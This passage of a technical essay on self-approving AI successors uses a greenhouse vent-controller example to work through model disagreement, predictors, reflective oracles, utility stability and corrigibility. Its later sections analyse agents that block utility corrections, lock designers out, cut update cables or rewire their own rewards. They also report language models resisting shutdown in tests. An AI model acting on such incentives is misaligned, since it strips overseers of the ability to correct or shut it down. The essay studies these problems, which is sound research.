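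The two agents can also disagree about the graph. In the parent's graph, heat lights the warning lamp and wilts the plants. Suppose the controller has records of the lamp and the wilting but not of the heat, and concludes that the lamp itself wilts the plants. Both graphs fit these records equally well, and both give a 0.66 probability of wilting on days when the lamp is lit. But if someone lights the lamp by hand, the parent expects wilting with probability 0.31, while the controller still expects it with probability 0.66.

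A new variable causes a more basic problem. If the controller acquires a mould detector that the parent never considered, the parent assigns no probabilities to the detector's readings, so the inequality above is undefined for them. The utility function may need translating too. Soares and Fallenstein describe a system that rates the world by how much diamond it contains, with diamond defined as an arrangement of atoms. If the system's world model describes quantum physics, somebody has to work out what in that model counts as an atom. They call this problem *ontology identification* and list it as open.

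A parent can handle any disagreement it foresees by adding a variable for which model is correct, as it did with the glass. Finding the correct model is then a matter of updating on evidence as usual. The parent can't do this for models it hasn't thought of, and a more capable successor is likely to find some of those.

### What disagreement costs

Soares doesn't discuss a successor with its own model, but the proof extends to one if the parent can prove a limit on the disagreement. Write V(o′, a′) for the parent's expected utility when the successor observes o′ and does a′, and V′(o′, a′) for the successor's. Suppose the two never differ by more than δ. Let a′ be the action the successor takes and f its fallback action:

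1. V(o′, a′) ≥ V′(o′, a′) − δ, by the limit on disagreement.
2. V′(o′, a′) ≥ V′(o′, f), because the successor either has a sound proof of this or takes its fallback.
3. V′(o′, f) ≥ V(o′, f) − δ, by the limit again.

Together these give V(o′, a′) ≥ V(o′, f) − 2δ. The parent averages this over the successor's observations and concludes that installing the successor is worth at least the value of the successor's fallback minus 2δ. The parent uses its own probabilities for the observations, so the bound stays the same even if the successor assigns them different probabilities.

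In the vent example, the controller's fallback was worth 0.54 and the parent's 0.50, a margin of 0.04. If δ is 0.03, the parent can guarantee only 0.54 − 2δ = 0.48, which is less than 0.50, so it can't approve the controller by this argument. The largest δ it could accept is 0.02. The same arithmetic applied to a maximizer with bounded estimation errors, but more computing power would shrink those errors. More computing power doesn't help here, because both agents may be calculating perfectly from different assumptions.

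The guarantee can't be improved without further information, as these values show:

| Air | Fallback, by parent's model | Fallback, by successor's | Other action, by parent's model | Other action, by successor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humid (0.6) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Dry (0.4) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The successor rates the two actions equally in each kind of air, so its verifier allows the other action. If the successor takes that action every time, the parent values the result at 0.6 × 0.44 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.48.

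The loss occurs only when the successor departs from its fallback. If the controller did so only in humid air, the loss would be at most 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, and the parent could approve the controller with 0.004 to spare. But to use this bound, the parent would have to predict when the controller will depart from its fallback.

The programmers can avoid the loss with a stricter verifier, which requires the successor to prove that its action beats the fallback by at least 2δ (0.06 here). Any action that passes is also at least as good as the fallback under the parent's model. The controller could still open the vents in stages, which is worth 0.8 in humid air, compared with 0.5 for the fallback. But it would have to give up improvements that it values at less than 0.06.

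All of this requires a value for δ. One way to get it is from the *total variation distance* between the two agents' probabilities, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use to compare predictions. For probabilities P and P′ over outcomes x, it is

D = ½ Σ |P(x) − P′(x)|, summed over every x.

The differences P′(x) − P(x) add up to zero, so the positive ones total D and the negative ones total −D. If every utility is between 0 and 1, the successor's expected utility therefore differs from the parent's by at most D in either direction.

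| What happens to the plants | Utility | Parent's probability | Successor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They thrive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| They survive | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| They die | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Here D is ½ × (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.03. The expected utilities are 0.65 and 0.67, so the real disagreement is 0.02.

The parent needs such a limit for every observation and every action, with the action entered through the do-operator. Agreement about past records is not enough. In the lamp example, the two agents assign the same probabilities to the records, but their probabilities for what lighting the lamp would do differ by 0.35. Even complete disagreement does little harm if it arises only after a very rare observation. If a smoke alarm goes off with probability 0.01, disagreeing about what to do next can lower expected utility by at most 0.01.

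### When someone reads the successor's code

Even with a shared model, the do-operator causes trouble if a third party acts on a prediction of the successor's choice. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box, but only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Because the contents are now fixed, taking both boxes always gains an extra $1,000. But players who take only the closed box usually leave with far more than those who take both.

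Suppose an insurer reads the vent controller's program before the controller runs. The insurer covers the greenhouse only if it works out that the controller will keep the vents half open, which is also the controller's fallback. The parent's own fallback is still worth 0.50.

| | Insurer covers the greenhouse | Insurer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Vents half open | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Vents fully open | 0.65 | 0.45 |

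The insurer's decision depends on the program, and no arrow runs to it from the vents, so setting the vents with the do-operator doesn't change the decision. Opening them fully therefore looks better by 0.05 whether or not the greenhouse has cover. A controller with a good suggester finds a proof of this and opens them fully, but the insurer has foreseen this and refused cover, so the controller gets 0.45. A controller with a broken suggester keeps the vents half open, gets the cover and ends up with 0.60.

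The parent has trouble even before that, with the fallback premise, which compares the parent's 0.50 with E_oa[U | do(A′ := π′_fb(O′))], the value of forcing the controller's node to follow its fallback. This value is 0.40 for the good controller, because the insurer has read a program that would really open the vents, and 0.60 for the broken one. The two controllers have the same verifier and the same fallback, so the parent can't tell which value applies without working out what the controller will do. In the original setting the parent had to predict only the fallback, a simple default program, but here it has to predict the successor itself, which the Vingean principle rules out.

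In Soares's proof, the target theorem still follows whenever the premises hold. A parent could make the fallback premise hold, with a value of 0.60, by imagining a program that always follows the fallback, because the insurer would cover a greenhouse run by that program. But the successor's verifier compares actions with the insurer's decision held fixed, so its inequalities don't apply to that value. A parent that combined the verifier's inequalities with the 0.60 figure would approve the good controller and get 0.45 instead of 0.50.

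The parent can still approve the controller if the insurer has little influence. For example, if half-open vents were worth 0.52 without insurance, the premise would hold whatever the insurer decided. It would also help if the controller used updateless decision theory, because it would then keep the vents half open and achieve 0.60.

Soares and Fallenstein's criticism of causal reasoning is about choosing actions, not approving successors. They argue that practical agents will have to deal with others acting on imperfect but well-informed predictions of them. They warn that causal reasoning may be powerful enough to support a system smarter than people, and that such a system could systematically act in undesirable ways even if it was otherwise aligned with human interests. The predictions needn't be very good for this to matter. In the insurance example, if the insurer is right more than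 62.5% of the time, a controller that keeps the vents half open does better than one that opens them.

Soares and Fallenstein don't have a replacement. A deterministic agent takes exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would have happened" if the same program had done something else. It is also unclear which other programs should change along with it. They ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

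### Programs as variables

Soares's graph has no node for the successor's program, so the arrow to the insurer has to start at the parent's action. *Mechanised causal graphs* provide such a node by pairing each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism variable for the controller's node is the controller's policy π′. Installing the controller means setting this variable, and the arrow to the insurer can start there.

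A group at DeepMind that included Ramana Kumar, who had worked on Botworld, used these graphs to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If somebody modifies a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that designed it are together an agent. By the same definition, a vent controller that follows a table of settings from the factory is not an agent, although the parent and the controller together may be.

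The definition treats mechanisms as fixed before the ordinary variables take their values. If a parent loads a new policy partway through, the graph needs an extra arrow from the parent's action to the controller's mechanism. Even when the insurer's arrow is drawn correctly, the parent can't infer from it what the insurer will find when it reads the program.

Related work gives some reason to expect a parent and a successor to arrive at similar graphs. According to *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026), *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent can adapt to changes in its environment only if it has learned the environment's causal structure. The result covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect utility through other variables in the environment. This excludes building a successor, which affects utility through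 what the successor does.

In 2025 Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to tasks with such intermediate variables. In one example, an agent controls a lawn sprinkler. The agent's decision affects the lawn's humidity, and its utility depends on the humidity and on how much water it wastes. Such results suggest that if parent and successor both cope well with changes in the same environment, their graphs will agree on the parts that matter for the task. But to rely on this, the parent would first have to show that its successor will cope well, which is close to what it was trying to prove.

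### Models that contain the agent using them

A parent could start with all computable models instead of adding rivals one by one. *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction, gives every computable hypothesis some weight, with more weight for those that have shorter descriptions. If the true model has positive weight in both agents' priors, and both see the same history, their predictions converge on the truth, so the total variation distance between the two agents' predictions shrinks towards zero. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound on the total prediction error, measured as relative entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from the true probabilities. For a true model with a prior weight of one in a million, the bound is about 20 bits over the whole future.

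Solomonoff induction is not computable, so an agent that uses it, such as AIXI, can't be part of any hypothesis the agent considers. Neither can a successor of the same kind.

*Reflective oracles* remove this obstacle. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query for answers they couldn't compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", where the program may query the same oracle. The oracle may answer at random when the probability equals p, which prevents a contradiction when a program queries it about itself. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would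 be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time at random, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy, as well as the best responses of agents that are uncertain which strategies in the class they face. Agents in this setting can therefore reason about others like themselves, even if their priors differ. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can approximate their answers ever more closely, although it can't determine how close it is at any point.

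These agents no longer need the same prior, but they do need the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can answer borderline questions differently. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption. They find it hard to justify for separate players, but sensible for one agent that models itself. A parent that builds its successor probably falls between these cases, since it could at least try to pass on its own approximation of the oracle.

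Meulemans and colleagues propose another kind of oracle, which answers questions about the predictions of one particular mixture of hypotheses. It is closer to Solomonoff induction, but every agent that uses it must have the same prior. Using it for a parent and successor therefore requires assuming again that they share a model.

Convergence also falls short of what the 2δ bound requires, because it covers only the consequences of actions the agents actually take, whereas the parent needs agreement about every action the successor might consider. An agent that is certain any departure from its habits would be a disaster may never try one, and so never learn otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in their general setting, any set of deterministic policies can be an equilibrium for agents with suitable beliefs of this kind. Two agents could therefore predict the greenhouse almost identically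 for years and still disagree completely about what would happen if somebody shut the vents.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) deals with models that leave something out. Suppose every second digit of a sequence repeats the digit before it, and the other digits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even the repetition. Kusum considers a hypothesis that uses the repetition rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The reflective oracle allows this hypothesis into the predictor's hypothesis class, so the predictor does at most a bounded amount worse than the hypothesis. Such a hypothesis would suit a parent that knows how the vents respond to commands but has no model of mould. But Kusum's results are about prediction, and a parent also needs to know what untried actions would do.

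### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent that can appear in its own model can predict its future actions instead of planning them. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues keep a single set of beliefs about what they will observe and do. The simplest version plans one step ahead, choosing the action with the highest expected utility on the assumption that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. A parent does nearly the same thing when it hands its later choices to a successor.

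These agents treat their own action as evidence about the world instead of using the do-operator, partly because today's prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. In the insurance example, such an agent would reason that if it keeps the vents half open, the insurer has probably foreseen this, and it would achieve 0.60. It would also cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. But it can make the mistake that the warning lamp illustrated.

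Planning one step ahead works only if the agent trusts its later self. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example much like the swimmer who feared giving up on the way to an island. Reaching the island is worth 1, staying on shore 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks it is less than 50% likely to swim, it stays on shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

Earlier work on agents of this kind excluded such cases by requiring, roughly, that an unusual action not leave the agent's later choices much further from optimal than they would otherwise have been. Wyeth argues that this condition practically assumes the conclusion. Wyeth and colleagues report that nobody has shown the condition to hold for any combination of strategies and environments, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

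Wyeth proposed the more transparent assumption that the agent gives nearly all its probability to the hypothesis that it will keep choosing by its present rule in its true environment. Wyeth aimed to prove that such an agent acts almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails to account for the fact that the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

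Meulemans and colleagues avoid the condition by having their agents plan further ahead as time goes on. The agents then converge to policies that are nearly optimal according to their own beliefs. But an agent that plans many steps ahead works out its later choices itself, as in backward induction, so the method doesn't help a parent that can't predict its successor.

Planning everything in advance has another drawback. Wyeth considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out. The robot therefore benefits from the same doubt that keeps the swimmer on shore, and an agent that was certain of its later self would lose that benefit.

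All these agents have unlimited computing power, so *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves open how AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat recursive self-improvement. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, which excludes a successor more capable than its parent.

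## A utility function that never changes

Soares's proof fails if parent and successor have different utility functions, even if they agree on every probability. U is the parent's utility function throughout the proof: in the target theorem, in the inequality that the successor's verifier checks, and in the fallback premise. Soares lists "the same utility function as the parent" among the things the parent must be able to prove about its successor.

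Suppose the vent controller's verifier checks inequalities about another function, W. The parent can still conclude from the soundness premise that the controller's actions are at least as good as its fallback, but only by W. The fallback premise compares the two fallbacks by U, so the parent can't combine the two results. If W rewards only a low electricity bill, the controller might soundly prove that it should shut the vents in humid air, even though shutting them is worth 0.1 by U and its fallback is worth 0.5.

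The 2δ bound still applies if W differs from U by at most δ on every outcome. W's values can also be very different from U's without doing harm. For example, W = 3U + 2 ranks choices by expected utility in the same order as U. But ranking outcomes in the same order isn't enough. W = U² does that, but an even chance of U = 1 or U = 0 has an expected W of 0.5, while a certain U = 0.6 has a W of only 0.36. A controller using W would take the gamble, even though its expected U is 0.1 lower.

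### Three ways to value a changed self

Soares requires the successor to share U, but an agent that can rewrite its own utility function may not keep it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) work out when such an agent will keep its utility function. The set-up is like the one Tětek and colleagues later used, but the agent can change its utility function as well as its policy, in any way and at any time. Everitt and colleagues measure the agent's performance by its original utility function, which they assume captures what its designers want.

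They define three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent values each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts the future as if its present policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it rewrites.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and predicts that its actions will come from whatever policy it has at the time.

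Suppose a greenhouse agent gets a utility of 0.8 at every step for tending the plants, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. It could replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every situation, but it would then have no reason to tend the plants. Suppose the results would be worth only 0.1 per step under its original function. In the table, u and π are the present utility function and policy, u_next and π_next are the ones the action installs, and V is the value of all later steps.

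| Agent | Value of an action | Keep the function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_next + 0.9 · V(π)] | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | E[u + 0.9 · V(π)] | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | E[u + 0.9 · V(π_next)] | 8 | 1.7 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal in every situation, because no policy can score higher. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make this switch. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its score. The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later policies, so better foresight wouldn't prevent the switch.

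An ignorant agent is indifferent between any two rewrites paired with the same action in the world, so it may damage itself by accident. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs, utilities and policies don't depend on the record of past rewrites.

A realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will install only policies whose actions are as good, by its original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. The model gives every observation a positive probability, so a policy that acts worse after some observation has a strictly lower expected value than the present one, and an optimal agent won't install it. The same argument applies at every later step.

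Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because these agents maximize the quantity that measures performance. The theorem also allows harmless changes, such as switching to a new utility function that leads to equally good actions. It doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with the board so that the board reports wins.

Soares's parent is realistic in this sense, since it uses its own U to judge the successor's actual policy. But the theorem is about an agent that has already found an optimal policy, whereas Soares's parent needs only a lower bound.

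Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives an informal version of the argument. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects that he would then kill them. The entry adds that an agent that wants to keep its goal may still fail to, because it may not be skilled enough to tell which rewrites preserve that goal.

### Goals learned from evidence

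Designers may want an agent to learn its goal instead of starting with the right one. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

Suppose the greenhouse's owner will announce tomorrow which crop to grow, with a 60% chance of tomatoes and a 40% chance of orchids. One design starts with a utility function that values only tomatoes and replaces it if the owner asks for orchids. Under the current function, waiting for the announcement is worth 0.6, while disabling the update and growing tomatoes is worth 1, so a realistic agent disables the update.

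A second design has a fixed utility function that gives 1 for growing whichever crop the owner wants. Ignoring the owner is then worth 0.6 and listening is worth 1, so the agent listens. The utility function can stay fixed because the owner's taste is a variable in the causal graph. Soares's proof can therefore cover an agent that learns what to value, provided the designers can write the whole learning rule into U at the start.

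A mistake in that rule then becomes permanent too. Soares and Fallenstein imagine training data that labels many observations of happy people as good. The simplest rule that fits the data may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and an agent that learned this might build animatronic figures. They argue that an agent uncertain about values would still resist changes to how it handles that uncertainty.

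### Concepts that a better model replaces

A fixed utility function also has to keep its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes, which was the difficulty with defining diamond in terms of atoms. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

As a remedy, de Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to. To find the translation, a program also looks for a reverse translation and adjusts both until each model simulates the other as accurately as possible.

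De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. In the best of ten runs, the translation matched the new right end to the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right end. The translation split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells.

That split would matter for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether the middle cell should count as half a success. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

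A successor with a new model would prove inequalities about the translated function. The parent could use these inequalities only if its own theory could relate that function to U, but it must approve the successor before anyone has found the new model. Defining utility by the agent's inputs, as AIXI does with its reward signal, avoids the crisis because the inputs stay the same. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, not the signal, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

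### When the designer got U wrong

A fixed U is useful if it is what the designers want. Every target theorem along the line of successors is about the same U, so people who trust the first agent's goal don't have to examine each successor's. If each handover could instead change the utility of any outcome by 0.01, the worst outcome could become the best after 100 handovers.

But Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* points out that many different utility functions are each stable in this way, so stability is no evidence that U is right. If U is wrong, the agent has a reason to resist correcting it. Suppose the designers realise that they forgot to include the neighbours' water supply in U, and send the vent controller a corrected function. Measured by its present U, the controller's expected utility is 0.72 if it carries on and 0.55 if it accepts the correction. It therefore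 gains by blocking the correction if doing so reduces the 0.72 by less than 0.17.

Soares's proof even gives the parent a reason to prefer a successor that nobody can correct. The proof treats interference by other agents as failed installation, so it makes no distinction between a designer overwriting the controller's policy and a cosmic ray corrupting it. The risk of such a failure can lower the value that the parent can prove for the controller. When it does, locking the designers out would make the controller easier to approve.

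In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with corrections despite its default incentive to resist them. They studied utility functions for an agent with a shutdown button and found none that demonstrably met all their requirements. Thornley describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

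Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that fears of catastrophic resistance to shutdown need stronger support. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and staying on could serve some of them while harming others. Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the expected results of staying on will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad notes that some natural replies deny this assumption.

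Designers could write a dislike of interference into U, but they would have to get that part right too. Soares and Fallenstein expect simple penalties for manipulation to fail, because an agent would look for forms of resistance that the definition of manipulation doesn't cover.

Experiments on language models don't settle the matter. Thorstad discusses a test of thirteen models in which three, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. In another test, three leading models stopped resisting when they were told how to let the shutdown happen. The resistance looks more like confusion about instructions than defence of a fixed utility function, although Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain that way.

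One attempt to combine a fixed utility function with correction is *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for its loss when someone changes its goal. If the best it can expect is 0.72 under the old goal and 0.60 under the new one, it receives an extra 0.12 after the switch, so it gains nothing by preventing the change. According to LessWrong's *Utility indifference*, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein showed that this version is flawed. The compensation subtracts the best expected result under the new goal, so it grows as that result gets worse.

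Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach. The agent can refuse any update at no cost, but its reward for an action is the value its original goal would give that action if it refused updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It also considers only its immediate reward. In the greenhouse, with a bonus of 0.01, the values might be:

| Action | Original goal: refuse | Original goal: accept | New goal: refuse | New goal: accept |
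|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the vents | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Cut the update cable, then run the vents | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The controller runs the vents under either goal, but it accepts updates only under the new one. Under the original goal, it refuses them, and it would cut the cable if it couldn't refuse. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value its own preservation for its own sake, with no loss of performance before an update arrives. The proof assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through its actions.

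This is consistent with *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 paper's criteria across a certain class of environments. That result applies to agents that give some weight to future rewards, and Hudson's agent gives them none.

Hudson needs an extension to make successors corrigible too. The definition of that property assumes a given set of actions that create agents without it. A parent would have to recognise those actions, and so reason about agents it may not be able to predict.

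### Whether a stable agent needs a fixed utility function

If an agent could approve its own design only by having a fixed utility function, designers would have to choose between tiling and easy correction. The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves a theorem that seems to point this way. It has two premises:

- **Consequentialism.** Each available action leads to a lottery, a probability distribution over a fixed, finite set of outcomes. The agent's choice, which may be random, depends only on the ordered list of lotteries.
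- **Reflective stability.** A leader appoints a successor, who will face one of several scenarios. If some candidate would produce the same lottery as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must give the same overall result as appointing that candidate.

According to the theorem, a consequentialist is reflectively stable exactly when it maximizes expected utility, with further utility functions to break ties. For example, an agent that always takes the first action on the list is a consequentialist, but it isn't stable, because the candidate successor that would act like it may be second on the list.

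The heart of the proof is that a stable agent can't reverse its preferences between scenarios. Suppose a leader prefers a 50% chance that the plants thrive to a 60% chance in scenario 1, but prefers 60% to 50% in scenario 2. Consider two appointments, each with an even chance of two scenarios:

1. The successor will face scenario 1 or 2. The first candidate acts like the leader and gives the plants a 50% or 60% chance, which averages 55%. The second gives them 50% in both, so the leader must pick the first.
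2. The successor will face scenario 1 or a scenario where every action gives 50%. The first candidate would choose 60% in scenario 1 and so averages 55%. The second acts like the leader and averages 50%, so the leader must pick the second.

In both cases the leader sees the same list, 55% and then 50%, but has to choose differently, which contradicts consequentialism. With more outcomes, a geometric version of the argument shows that all the leader's choices must favour a single direction in the space of lotteries, and that direction defines a utility function.

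The theorem shows that if an agent's rule for choosing is fixed and stable, it must be expected-utility maximization. It doesn't show that a stable agent must have a fixed utility function, because the first premise already assumes a fixed rule. An agent that changed its goal in March could respond to the same list differently in February and April, so it wouldn't count as a consequentialist. The set of outcomes is also fixed, which excludes new concepts. Finally, the theorem assumes that the leader knows the exact lottery each candidate would produce, which a parent can't work out for a more capable successor.

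A reader objected to the first premise because people sometimes value an action for itself, such as climbing a mountain. The post's author replied that counting the climb as part of the outcome would break the theorem, because the proof relies on being able to attach any lottery to any action. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that dislikes tampering with its own off switch whatever the consequences, so it doesn't rule out such an agent being both stable and open to correction.
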